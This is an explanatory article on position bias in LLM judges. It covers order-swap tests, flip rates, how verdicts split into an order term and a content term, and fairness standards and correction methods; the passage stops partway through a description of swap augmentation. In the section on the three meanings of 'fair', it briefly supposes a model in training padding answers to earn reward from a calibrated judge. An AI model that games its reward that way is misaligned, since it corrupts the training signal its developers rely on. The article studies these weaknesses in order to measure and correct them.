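# Does order-swap invariance make AI judges fair?

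## What does the order-swap test measure?

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates answers written by other models or people. A pairwise judge reads a question and two candidate answers in one prompt and picks the better candidate, while a pointwise judge scores each candidate alone. Developers use judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and pairwise comparison has become the dominant format. However, a pairwise judge often changes its verdict when the two candidates swap places in the prompt. This well-known defect is called position bias, a tendency to favour a candidate because of its position. Training can reduce position bias, sometimes so much that the same candidate wins in either order, which is called order-swap invariance. Whether such a judge is also fair depends on what the swap test measures.

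Judges matter because benchmarks, leaderboards and model training rely on their verdicts. MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, uses judges in place of human graders. Leaderboards turn their verdicts into rankings. For example, *CodeHOI* (Park, Chang and Park, 2026) had one model, Claude Opus 5.5, compare computer animations of hands handling objects, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. In training, verdicts serve as rewards that determine which of its own answers a model learns to imitate.

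A judge that depends on answer order can do real damage in training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the judge RRM-7B scored 75.8 on PPE-IFEval, an instruction-following test, and changing the order of the answers moved that score by 46.2 points. A model that took its rewards from this judge in a fixed order would learn partly from the order in which the training code listed the answers.

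The order of two candidates should not affect which one a judge prefers, because swapping them changes neither one. If one candidate is better and the winner changes with the order, one of the two verdicts is wrong. Detecting this error requires no human labels, which makes the swap test cheap and probably explains much of its popularity. However, the test cannot show which verdict was wrong, and it misses every pair on which the judge picks the worse candidate both times.

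### One pair, two orders

A pair from *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer, shows how the test works. A user wants a brief introduction to the Booking app and a list of its advantages. Both candidates contain the same answer and a sponsored sentence about Expedia. Candidate End has the sentence after the final line, and candidate Early has it near the top. The prompt labels whichever candidate comes first "Version A" and the other "Version B".

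Suppose End comes first and the judge returns A. End has won. Now the candidates trade places, so that Early is Version A and End is Version B. If the judge still favours End, it must return B. The letter has to change so that the winner can stay the same. There are four possible outcomes when the judge may not declare a tie:

| Verdict with End first | Verdict with Early first | Winners | Result |
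|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | End, End | consistent |
| B | A | Early, Early | consistent |
| A | A | End, Early | flip towards the first slot |
| B | B | Early, End | flip towards the second slot |

A flip is a pair on which the winning candidate changes after the swap. A judge that always returns A flips on every pair, even though its letter never changes, because A labels the other candidate after the swap. Where ties are allowed, Ai and colleagues require a tie to remain a tie. Their "swap error" is the share of verdicts that break any of these rules.

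### From flips to rates

Consistency is the share of pairs on which the same candidate wins in both orders. Consistent accuracy is the share on which the *correct* candidate wins in both orders, so measuring it requires an independent label of which candidate is correct. For example, if a judge compares 100 pairs without ties, is consistent on 70, and is right on 55 of those 70, its consistent accuracy is 55%, its consistently wrong rate is 15%, and its choice changes with the order on the remaining 30 pairs.

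Ordinary accuracy does not separate flips from consistent verdicts. On each flipped pair, the judge picks the correct winner in exactly one of the two orders, so half of its verdicts on those pairs count as correct. Its accuracy, averaged over both orders, is the 55% of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half of the 30% it flips on, or 70%.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, made the most systematic early study of position bias, with 15 judges, two benchmarks and more than 150,000 judgements. Alongside consistency they proposed a measure with the name "preference fairness". Let f be the number of flips towards the first slot and s the number towards the second. Their raw score multiplies each count by its share of all flips and takes the difference:

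s × s/(s + f) − f × f/(s + f)

The numerator, s² − f², factors into (s − f)(s + f), so the expression simplifies to s − f. Shi and colleagues then rescale it to run from −1, when every pair flips towards the first slot, to +1, when every pair flips towards the second. They call a score of zero "preference fair".

So the measure is the net lean of the flips, and "fairness" is a generous name for it. It carries no information about whether the winner deserved to win, or about other biases such as a taste for long answers, for a certain style or for the judge's own writing. It does not even capture how often order decides the verdict. Three invented judges, each with 100 pairs, make the last point:

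| Judge | Same candidate wins both times | Flips to first slot | Flips to second slot | Flip rate | Net lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 15 | 15 | 30% | 0 |
| Q | 70 | 28 | 2 | 30% | −0.26 |
| R | 94 | 6 | 0 | 6% | −0.06 |

Judge P has a perfect score for preference fairness because its flips in the two directions cancel out. Yet 30 of its 100 verdicts would flip if the candidates were swapped. Judge R has a slightly worse score, but its verdicts depend on order a fifth as often.

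Real judges behave like P. On the software benchmark DevBench, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo had a consistency of 0.76 and a preference fairness of −0.02, meaning that its verdict flipped on about a quarter of pairs, with almost no net preference for either slot. Claude-3-Haiku had a consistency of 0.23 and a preference fairness of 0.75 on the same benchmark, so its verdict flipped on most pairs, and nearly all of those flips favored the second slot.

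Both are old models, but GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern. When Ai and colleagues asked it which version it preferred overall, with the advertisements unlabelled, it chose Version A in 49.0% of its non-tie verdicts. Their estimate of its order effect was indistinguishable from zero, but its swap error on the same question was 23.26%.

The leans cancel partly because they vary with the material. Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 0.01 for preference fairness on MT-Bench and 0.22 on DevBench. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats seven political science studies with a model called JEV. In two of the studies, JEV's verdicts flipped at nearly the same rate, 8.8% and 8.5% of pairs. In one, the flips leaned towards the second slot (a net bias of −0.0358 on the probability scale, where negative values favour that slot), and in the other the net bias was 0.0030. One would expect a near-zero average across enough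 different questions, even from a judge that order influences on many individual pairs.

Which number matters depends on how the verdicts are used. For a leaderboard that always lists one system first, net lean matters because it gives that system extra wins. Randomising the order removes most of that advantage. The flips remain as noise, which shrinks as comparisons accumulate. A reward based on a single verdict gets no such averaging, so the flip rate is the relevant number.

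### Order or chance?

Some flips in a swap test come from randomness rather than the swap. Language models usually choose their words by random sampling, so the same prompt can produce A on one run and B on the next. A judge that tossed a coin would flip on half of all pairs without any position bias.

Running the same order more than once makes it possible to separate the two causes. Suppose a judge picks candidate X with probability p when X is first and q when X is second. Two runs in opposite orders produce different winners with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs in the same order produce different winners with probability 2p(1 − p) if X is first, or 2q(1 − q) if X is second. Subtracting the average of the two same-order rates from the opposite-order rate leaves (p − q)².

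For the coin-tosser, p and q are both 0.5 and the remainder is zero. For a judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, two verdicts disagree 66% of the time when the order is swapped and 30% of the time when it stays the same. The remainder, 36 percentage points, is due to order. Chance accounts for the other 30 points, nearly half of the raw flip rate.

The same-order flip rate varies widely between set-ups. In *JEV versus LLMs*, repeating 493 identical requests changed the winner in only 1.4% of cases, so order accounts for most of the swap-test flip rates of 8.8% and 8.5%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a mean flip rate of 14% when comparisons were rerun unchanged. For those judges, a 14% flip rate in a swap test would be no evidence of position bias.

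Shi and colleagues tested for random variation with a measure they call repetition stability. They gave each judge the same prompt three times, recorded the share of verdicts that went to the most frequent choice, and averaged over prompts. Most judges scored above 0.85, so they concluded that position bias in capable judges is not random variation. This seems right for the best of them. GPT-3.5-Turbo's stability on DevBench was 0.99, so chance can explain very little of its 24% inconsistency.

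However, even random verdicts score fairly high on this scale. With two options and three runs, the most frequent choice always gets at least two thirds of the verdicts, and choosing at random gives an average stability of 0.75. A stability of 0.96 still means that one run disagreed with the other two on roughly one prompt in eight.

Many swap tests skip the repeated runs. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) define an instability score as the share of pairs whose verdicts fail to reverse under the swap, and they acknowledge that it mixes position bias with randomness. They repeated the whole evaluation ten times for two models and found that the score barely changed. This shows that the average is reproducible, but not how many of the failures to reverse were due to chance, because an average over 9,750 pairs can stay steady while individual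 verdicts change between runs.

### What recent tests have found

The test dates from the first wave of work on LLM judges, and two ideas from that work are still in use. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) measured consistency under the swap and counted a pair with conflicting verdicts as a tie. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang et al., 2023) found that conflicts become rarer as the gap between the candidates' scores grows.

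Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, provide unusually complete counts. They took 1,000 pairs of machine-written news summaries and had three judges compare each pair in both orders, with the sampling temperature at zero to suppress randomness. The judges could declare a tie. The pairs whose outcome changed divide as follows:

| Judge | First slot wins both times | Second slot wins both times | Other changes | Total changed |
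|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | 329 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | 142 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | 908 |

The "other" column must consist of pairs with a tie in one order and a winner in the other, because no other combination is left. Claude-Haiku-4.5 picked whichever summary came second on 794 of 1,000 pairs, so its verdicts on these summaries are close to worthless when each pair is judged in only one order.

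Zhang and colleagues also fit a statistical model in which each judge has one number, β, that measures how strongly it favors the first slot. The log-odds that the judge picks candidate X over Y are 2θ + 2β when X is first and 2θ − 2β when X is second, where θ is the strength of the judge's preference for X itself. Adding the two expressions isolates θ and subtracting them isolates β, so separating the two requires testing both orders. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they estimate β at about −0.11, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, and they describe the judge as effectively position-invariant.

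But 142 of its 1,000 outcomes changed under the swap. The coefficient is a net measure, like preference fairness, so the 38 flips one way partly offset the 68 the other way. Without sampling noise, a single fixed pull would produce flips in only one direction. Flips in both directions at temperature zero suggest that the pull differs from pair to pair, although some may come from remaining randomness in how the models run.

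Ai and colleagues tested eight frontier judges from 2025 and 2026 on their advertisement pairs and found a mean swap error of 31.40%. Grok-4.1 had the lowest average, at 24.36%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged about 44%. They ran each judge only once per order, so these figures partly reflect chance.

As a check on their leaderboard, Park and colleagues ran the order-swap test on four newer models. Each model judged the same 120 pairs of hand animations in both orders. The preference changed on 20.0% of pairs for Claude Opus 5.5, 16.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 15.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 11.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The best and worst of these results differ by ten pairs. The leaderboard scores each flipped pair as half a win for each side, much as Zheng and colleagues did in 2023. This keeps order from favouring either side, but it discards up to a fifth of the comparisons as uninformative.

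It would be tempting to line these numbers up by date and read off an improvement. They do not support that, for several reasons.

Difficulty is probably the largest factor. Ai and colleagues used candidates that were almost the same text with one sentence moved, and judges reverse their verdicts more often on close pairs. Shi and colleagues found that consistency rises with the quality gap between candidates and is barely related to prompt length. Feng and colleagues compared two sets of answers to the same questions, one from six models of very different ability and the other entirely from Gemini-2.5-Flash. Judges were about 200% more inconsistent on the second set, and even the best of them, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5, failed to hold a stable preference in nearly a quarter of the hard cases.

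The hard set resembles how judges are used in training, where the candidates typically come from one model, so flip rates from easy benchmarks likely understate the problem there. Human evaluators in the same study were also inconsistent, reaching an instability of 0.332 on complex tasks.

The wording of the question also affects swap error, even when the judge and the pairs stay the same. GPT-5.4's swap error on labelled advertisements was 13.12% when it was asked which advertisement it preferred overall and 51.58% when it was asked which it would be more likely to click. Order may have affected the click answers more because the model has no clicking habits to base them on.

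Ties further complicate the comparison. Ai and colleagues told their judges to choose a tie when uncertain. When asked which version better preserved the helpfulness of an unlabelled answer, Gemini-3.1-Pro declared a tie 91% of the time. Its swap error there was only 12.27%, because a judge that nearly always declares a tie picks few winners that a swap could reverse. GPT-5.4 declared a tie on 3% of the same items and had an error of 25.97%. Gemini's lower error reflects its frequent ties at least as much as resistance to order. But frequent ties don't guarantee a low error. Llama-4-Maverick declared a tie on 79% of these items and still had an error of 32.30%.

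The studies also count different things. Swap error includes a change from a tie to a win. If Zhang and colleagues' table included only full reversals of the winner, GPT-4o-mini's rate would fall from 32.9% to 30.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 14.2% to 10.6%. The 46.2 points for RRM-7B are the difference in its accuracy between the two orders. The share of pairs whose verdict changed is at least that large and can be much larger, because flips from right to wrong cancel flips from wrong to right. Invalid outputs can also distort a score. In Shi and colleagues' results, Gemini-1.5-Flash has the highest consistency of any judge on DevBench, 0.92, but it failed to return a usable verdict 96% of the time.

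## Can a judge ignore order and still be unfair?

A judge can ignore order and still be unfair, for example by always picking the longer answer. Swapping two answers doesn't change their lengths, so the judge picks the same one both times and its consistency is 100%, even if the longer answer is always wrong. A judge would be just as consistent if it always picked its own writing, the answer with more bullet points, or the worse answer.

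These examples are simplified extremes. A real judge responds to order, quality and surface features at once. It is harder to assess a judge whose verdicts stop flipping during training when the order is swapped, because whether it has become fairer depends on which of those influences changed. A little algebra helps to separate them.

### The order term and the content term

Take two candidates, a and b. Let L(a,b) be the log-odds that the first-displayed candidate wins when a comes first: the natural logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. L(b,a) is the same quantity when b comes first. Now define

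d = (L(a,b) − L(b,a))/2

p = (L(a,b) + L(b,a))/2

The content term d is the judge's preference for a over b, whatever its source. The order term p is the judge's pull towards the first slot on this pair, and it is negative if the pull is towards the second. The original log-odds are L(a,b) = p + d and L(b,a) = p − d. The split requires no assumptions about how the judge works, since any two numbers have a half-sum and a half-difference.

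Suppose the judge returns whichever verdict is more probable. Then a wins if p + d > 0 when a comes first, and if p − d < 0 when b comes first. So a wins in both orders exactly when d > |p|, where |p| is the size of the order term, and b wins in both exactly when d < −|p|. When |p| > |d|, swapping the order flips the verdict.

For the judge that picks the longer answer, L depends only on the difference in length. Swapping the candidates reverses the sign of that difference, so L(b,a) = −L(a,b) and p = 0. Any judge that gives each candidate a score and picks the one with the higher score also has p = 0, whatever the score measures.

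The flip rule is derived from the definitions and is not a published finding, but the split has a close precedent. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) asked three judges for graded verdicts, from +2 for a strong win by the first answer to −2 for a strong win by the second. They ran 500 comparisons per judge in both orders and calculated the same half-sum and half-difference, using the verdict scores instead of log-odds. The average order term was −0.33 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which favoured the second slot, and +0.89 for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, which favoured the first much more strongly.

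The judges also compared an answer with itself. The content term is zero in this case, so any preference comes from position. Nemotron declared a tie on only 42.3% of these comparisons, and its mean verdict was +0.92, close to its order term on ordinary pairs. DeepSeek declared a tie on 95.8% and Qwen on 99.6%. Yet order clearly affected both when the answers differed, so their order term is not constant. It nearly vanishes on identical texts, perhaps because the judge detects that they are identical. Testing these two judges only on identical answers would therefore wrongly suggest that they have almost no position bias.

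### Two ways to stop a flip

Flips become rarer when the order term shrinks. They also become rarer when the content term grows, even if the position bias doesn't change.

Suppose a judge starts with d = 0.4 and p = 0.6. The order term is larger, so the verdict flips. One kind of training cuts the order term to 0.1. Another teaches the judge to give more weight to length and, because a happens to be the longer answer, raises the content term to 0.9. The numbers are invented:

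| Judge | p | d | L(a,b) | L(b,a) | Winners | Chance that a wins, first / second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | a, b | 73% / 45% |
| Smaller order term | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | a, a | 62% / 57% |
| More weight on length | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.3 | a, a | 82% / 57% |

The two trained judges each pick a in both orders, so their verdicts are the same. Their probabilities are also the same when b comes first. But when a comes first, a wins 62% of the time with one judge and 82% with the other.

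Measuring that difference requires log-odds or repeated samples. Some models expose the probability of each possible next word, which gives the log-odds of a one-letter verdict directly. With other models, one can run each order many times and count the verdicts. With 100 runs per order, the standard error here is four or five percentage points, small enough to separate 62% from 82%. Judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict need repeated runs even if they expose probabilities, because the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning that precedes it. Very confident judges are harder to measure with repeated runs, because 100 matching verdicts show only that the log-odds are probably above about 3.5.

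The same ambiguity affects whole benchmarks. Suppose the order term is 0.6 on every pair, and the content term is normally distributed across pairs with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Then 45% of pairs flip. Halving the order term lowers this to 24%, and so does doubling every content term, because the flip rate depends only on the ratio between the two. A reported rise in consistency from 55% to 76% could therefore come from either change.

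The judge with more weight on length has improved on this pair, since order now matters less relative to everything else, but the improvement depends on the difference in length. If a and b were equally long, and otherwise as before, the extra 0.5 would disappear, d would fall back to 0.4, and the flip would return. A second swap test on pairs of equal length would therefore be informative, although such pairs may also be closer in quality and flip more often for that reason.

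Removing the order term doesn't make the verdict right, either. If b is the better answer in the example, the original judge was right in one of the two orders, while both trained judges are wrong in both. In that case, even the training that worked as intended only exposed a content preference for the worse answer.

### Taste tests and home advantage

Statisticians separated order from preference long before language models existed. The standard tool for paired comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor i a strength π_i and says that i beats j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). In a taste test, however, people may favour whatever they try first, and in sport the home team has an advantage. As Butler and Whelan (2000) explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Davidson and Beaver handled both cases in 1977 by adding one parameter.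 If i comes first, or plays at home, it wins with probability

γπ_i/(γπ_i + π_j)

The odds of a win for i are then γπ_i/π_j, and their logarithm is (log π_i − log π_j) + log γ. The difference in log strength changes sign when i and j trade places, so it is the content term. Log γ stays the same, so it is the order term.

Unlike the plain split, the model assumes that each competitor has a single strength and that γ is the same for every pair. Butler and Whelan also describe a version in which each team has one strength at home and another away. Applying the same half-sum to that version gives an order term equal to the average of the two teams' home advantages. For a judge, this would mean that some answers gain more than others from coming first, which is one possible reason why the same judge can flip towards the first slot on some pairs and towards the second on others.

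Several recent papers apply the idea to language models. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) model a separate order effect for each judge and collect more than 410,000 judgements from 21 judges in both orders. They also show that the order effect can sometimes be estimated when no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge compares x with y, y with z, and z with x, and the first-named answer always comes first. If each answer has a single score, adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves three times the order effect.

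The size of these effects varies widely between models. In the model that Zhang and colleagues fit to comparisons of news summaries, the order term, which is twice their coefficient β, is about −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini (β = −0.57) and −4.7 for Claude-Haiku-4.5 (β = −2.35). Given two summaries that it rated equally, Claude-Haiku-4.5 would choose the second about 99% of the time, excluding ties. The first summary would need a content advantage of 4.7 to have an even chance of being chosen.

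### What remains after the order term is gone

The content term lumps together everything that moves with a candidate when it changes places. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR* what some of these parts look like. They model the log-odds that the first answer wins as the sum of four terms:

- the difference between the two candidates' quality scores, multiplied by the judge's sensitivity to quality;
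- a constant for position;
- a length effect, based on the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths;
- a family effect, which applies when exactly one of the answers comes from the judge's own model family.

Swapping the candidates inverts the length ratio, so its logarithm changes sign. The family term also changes sign, and only the position constant stays the same. Length bias and favouritism towards a model family therefore belong to the content term alongside quality, and a swap test cannot separate the three.

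The content term includes errors as well as biases, and both persist when the answers are swapped. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judgement error, where the judge misestimates quality because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, from a judgement bias, where a feature irrelevant to the task shifts the verdict. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it miscalculates has made an error, but one that accepts it because the answer cites an impressive book is biased.

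The content term probably reflects quality much more in some judges than in others. Gondara and colleagues used GPT-4's scores as a reference and correlated each judge's content term with the difference between the two answers' scores. The correlation was 0.44 for DeepSeek, 0.37 for Qwen and only 0.10 for Nemotron. Noise lowers these correlations somewhat, and GPT-4's scores have their own biases. Still, removing Nemotron's order term would leave preferences that are only weakly related to the reference scores.

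To correct for order effects, many evaluators run the judge in both orders and average the two probabilities that a wins. The average is above one half exactly when the content term d is positive, so the averaged verdict depends only on the sign of d. It passes every swap test by construction, but it keeps any preference the judge has for length.

Liu and colleagues show that averaging over the two orders also makes a judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. Let D be the chance that the first of two equally good answers wins minus the chance that the second does. When two answers are close in quality, averaging multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity by about 1 − D². If the first of two equally good answers wins 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the judge's apparent sensitivity falls to about 36% of its actual value. In their data, Llama-4-Scout's estimated sensitivity after averaging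 was 54% of the estimate from a statistical model that included position. This matters when a leaderboard gives more weight to judges that seem more sensitive. On MT-Bench, the fit without position ranked claude-v1 first, while the fit with position ranked GPT-4 first, in line with human votes.

Separating quality from family within the content term is harder than removing the order term. Swapping the candidates isolates the effect of order because everything else stays the same, but no similar operation separates quality from family. Liu and colleagues describe a setting with two model families in which the data cannot distinguish between two explanations. If judges from family 1 prefer that family's answers more strongly than judges from family 2 do, family 1's judges may be partial, or its answers may really be better and family 2's judges may fail to credit them. The data cannot show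 which is true because raising one family's quality scores and adjusting the family effects to compensate leaves every predicted verdict unchanged.

### Three meanings of "fair"

Researchers use at least three different standards when they call a judge unbiased, and a judge can meet one while failing another.

Swap consistency is the narrowest: the same candidate wins in both orders. A much broader standard comes from work on spurious correlations, which are cases where a model relies on something that should not matter. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write Z for the thing that should not matter and X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z, with all else fixed. They call a model f counterfactually invariant when changing Z alone never changes the model's output, so that

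f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′ (apart from cases with probability zero). Swap consistency is the special case in which Z is display order and f returns the winning candidate. A fair judge in this broader sense would also have to give the same verdict if someone padded an answer, changed its formatting or disguised its author.

Order is easy to test because anyone can create the counterfactual by swapping the candidates. Testing for length requires the shorter answer that the writer would have produced with everything else unchanged, and it is not always clear what that would be. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic product reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful review. Shortening it would remove some of what made it helpful. They leave it to the analyst to decide which influences count as spurious.

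When nobody can produce the counterfactuals, researchers can look for statistical signs of invariance, but the right sign depends on how the data arose. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. A judge that is always right then picks the longer answer more often, so its preference depends on length overall, though it is independent of length given which answer is better. Veitch and colleagues prove that, in the causal settings they study, counterfactual invariance implies either overall independence or this conditional independence. They also note that the two conditions are generally incompatible, and that meeting the right one does not prove invariance, because it concerns distributions and not individual cases.

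The third standard is calibration across groups of comparisons. Stradiotti and colleagues (2026), in *A CallM Judge is a Better Judge*, start from the judge's stated confidence f(X) that the first answer is better. Y is 1 if a human prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise. For a group g, such as all comparisons in which one particular answer is the longer one, they define bias as

max over I of | E[ Y − f(X) | X in g, f(X) in I ] |

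where I runs over bands of confidence, such as 70% to 80%. In words: within each group and each band, the judge's confidence should match how often humans agree. If the judge is 80% confident in the longer answer across many comparisons, humans should prefer it in about 80% of them.

Stradiotti and colleagues' method, CallM, corrects the judge's confidence without changing the judge itself. It learns from human-labelled comparisons where that confidence is systematically wrong, using a numerical representation of the difference between the two answers. They tested it on five datasets with Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. The median reduction in calibration error was about 64% for groups defined by position, 60% for length and 46% for model family, compared with at most 36%, 22% and 31% for any other method they tried. Accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average, so the correction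 also fixed some wrong verdicts.

Their results also show how little swap consistency buys by this standard. On PKU, a dataset of 73,900 comparisons of answers to safety-related prompts, the errors (in per cent, lower is better) were:

| Method | Position groups | Length groups |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 12.34 | 22.47 |
| Average of both orders | 7.91 | 19.25 |
| CallM | 2.78 | 5.55 |

The averaged judge is perfectly swap-consistent, but its error across length groups is only about a seventh lower than the raw judge's. It still has some error across position groups because the measure includes all miscalibration within a group, whatever its cause, so a judge that is overconfident everywhere will be overconfident in the position groups too. On another dataset, ArenaExpl, the raw judge's error was 16.11 for both position groups and family groups, which suggests that general overconfidence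 accounts for a good part of both. The paper acknowledges that its notion of bias cannot identify whether position or length caused a verdict.

Four invented judges show how the standards come apart. Assume that humans pick the longer answer 65% of the time.

| Judge | Swap-consistent? | Unmoved by padding? | Calibrated across length groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain that the longer answer is better | yes | no | no |
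| Always 65% confident in the longer answer | yes | no | yes |
| Picks on quality alone, 99% confident where humans agree 80% of the time | yes | yes | no |
| Looks only at the quality of the first answer | no | yes | yes |

The judge that is always 65% confident in the longer answer has no length bias by the calibration standard, because its confidence matches how often people vote for that answer. But anyone could make it favor their answer by padding it. The people voting may themselves be biased toward longer answers, and calibrating a judge to their votes reproduces that bias.

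A judge that looks only at the first answer can be perfectly calibrated and still change its choice when the order is swapped. Suppose half of all answers are good and half are poor, at every length, and display order is random. Suppose also that humans always prefer a good answer to a poor one and otherwise split evenly, regardless of length. A good answer in the first slot then wins 75% of the time and a poor one 25%. If the judge reports exactly those probabilities, it is perfectly calibrated, overall and in every group defined by length or position. But swapping the order changes its choice on half of all pairs, because it picks whichever answer is shown first when both are good and whichever is shown second when both are poor.

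The right standard depends on how the judge is used. Calibration is close to what one wants for estimating how often humans would prefer one system over another. A calibrated judge is less safe as a training reward, because its confidence matches human votes for the kinds of answers in the calibration data, and a model in training will start producing different kinds if padding earns a reward. Counterfactual invariance addresses changes like padding, so it seems the better standard for training, though it is by far the hardest to check.

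### Judges that never see an order

Pointwise judges score one answer at a time, so they have no first slot to favour. The comparison implied by their scores has an order term of exactly zero, apart from random variation in the scores. Zhou and colleagues tested seven models trained to score single answers and eleven that write out their judgements, and found substantial biases in both kinds. This suggests that position is not the root of the other biases, since pointwise judges would then be free of them.

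Order can affect the result even when the judge ignores it, because something other than the judge has to break ties. Gondara and colleagues found that, on a scale from 1 to 5, two or more answers shared the top score on 60% to 66% of prompts, depending on the judge. They broke these ties at random, but code that keeps the first answer in the list would reintroduce a position bias that no inspection of the judge could reveal.

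A last piece of evidence comes from judges that do see both answers. Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, built a tool that compiles a named expert's public work into a file for an AI agent. Four judges then compared 112 pairs of answers and decided which sounded more like the expert. One answer in each pair drew on the compiled file. The other drew on a model's general impression of the person, which Kassis calls a stereotype. Two judges significantly preferred the stereotype. They were also the two most consistent under the swap on that question, in both sets of tasks:

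| Judge | Votes for the sourced answer | Consistency on likeness (engineering tasks / open prompts) | Consistency on quality (engineering tasks / open prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 41% | 0.72 / 0.93 | 0.70 / 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37% | 0.58 / 0.88 | 0.54 / 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra Pro | 51% | 0.54 / 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 0.42 / 0.71 | 0.32 / 0.35 |

The flip rule would predict this pattern if a preference for the stereotype enlarged the content term. But any strong preference would have the same effect, including a correct one, and there is no outside key showing which answers really resembled the expert. The judges could also declare ties, which makes their consistency harder to compare. The pattern did not hold when the same judges rated the quality of advice. In that test, GPT-5.6 Terra Pro was the most consistent on engineering tasks and tied with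 Claude Opus 5 on open prompts. Kassis calls the finding exploratory, and with only four judges, any given two would rank as the top two by chance one time in six.

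## How are judges made to ignore order?

Some methods leave the judge unchanged and correct its verdicts afterwards. Others retrain it, and a few change how the model processes its input so that order cannot affect the result. All of them target the order term, but they differ much more in what they do to the content term, which ranges from nothing to a direct comparison with correct labels.

### Correcting an unchanged judge

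The simplest fix is to average the judge's probabilities over both orders, which makes the verdict independent of order. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) prove a general version of this in *Test-Time Symmetrization*. If an input has a finite set of equivalent versions, such as the possible orders of a list, averaging the model's outputs over all of them gives the same result whichever version one starts from. This works for any model without retraining.

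They also prove that extra runs in one order cannot replace runs in the other. Suppose a judge picks *a* 73% of the time when *a* comes first. If it picks *a* 45% of the time when *b* comes first, the average is 59% and *a* wins. If it picks *a* only 10% of the time when *b* comes first, the average is 41.5% and *b* wins. No number of extra runs with *a* first could show which case is true.

Averaging over every order takes two calls for two candidates, but about 3.6 million for ten candidates ranked at once. Tahmasebi and Weber show that a random sample of orders approximates the full average, and that the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of orders. Going from ten candidates to twenty multiplies the number of orders by about 670 billion but less than triples the sample needed. They tested the method on graph problems, logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions,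 not on judges.

Averaging works best when the judge returns probabilities. If it returns only a letter in each order, two conflicting letters cancel out, and many evaluators then declare a tie. This rule discards the judge's preference in every such pair, while averaging probabilities still picks the candidate that the content term favours.

The tie rule can lower accuracy. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (not the paper by Shi and colleagues with the same main title), applied it to five judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficially attractive features. Soumik reports a loss of 4 to 13 percentage points, but the detailed results for the plain tie rule show losses from 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 11.1 for GPT-4o. The 13-point loss was for Llama 3.3-70B under a variant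 that combines the tie rule with a longer prompt asking for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning.

The tie rule lowers accuracy on LLMBar because every pair has a right answer, so a tie always counts as wrong. Under ordinary accuracy, a judge gets credit for half of its flipped pairs. The tie rule removes that credit, so the judge loses half its flip rate in accuracy. GPT-4o's loss therefore suggests that it flipped on about 22% of the LLMBar pairs.

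How much harm the tie rule does depends on how the verdicts are used. If a tie earned half a point, the rule would not lower accuracy on average, which is why it does little harm on a leaderboard. Soumik gives no partial credit because most systems that use a judge need a definite verdict. On MT-Bench, where 24% of the human labels are ties, the same rule raised agreement with humans by 0.7 to 4.7 points. With the longer prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts in the two orders conflicted less often, so only 12% of MT-Bench pairs became ties, compared with 33% under the plain rule.

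A cheaper correction, PriDe, avoids running every pair twice. As Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, describe it, PriDe runs a small sample of pairs in both orders, estimates how strongly the judge favours each letter regardless of content, and divides that preference out of all later verdicts. With two candidates, this roughly means subtracting the average order term p̄ from the log-odds:

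corrected L(a,b) = d + (p − p̄)

PriDe removes a judge's average preference for one position, but not the variation in that preference between pairs. It should help a lot with a judge like Claude-Haiku-4.5, which picked the second news summary almost regardless of content. It can do little for a judge that favors the first position on some pairs and the second on others, because that judge's average preference is already close to zero.

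### Training on both orders

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, were early critics of the tie rule. They called it a compromise that doubles the cost and leaves the judge as unreliable as before. Instead, they trained their own judges to imitate 100,000 judgements by GPT-4, and added a step called swap augmentation. It works as follows:

1. Take a training example with two answers, GPT-4's score for each, and GPT-4's written reasons.
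2. Exchange the two answers.
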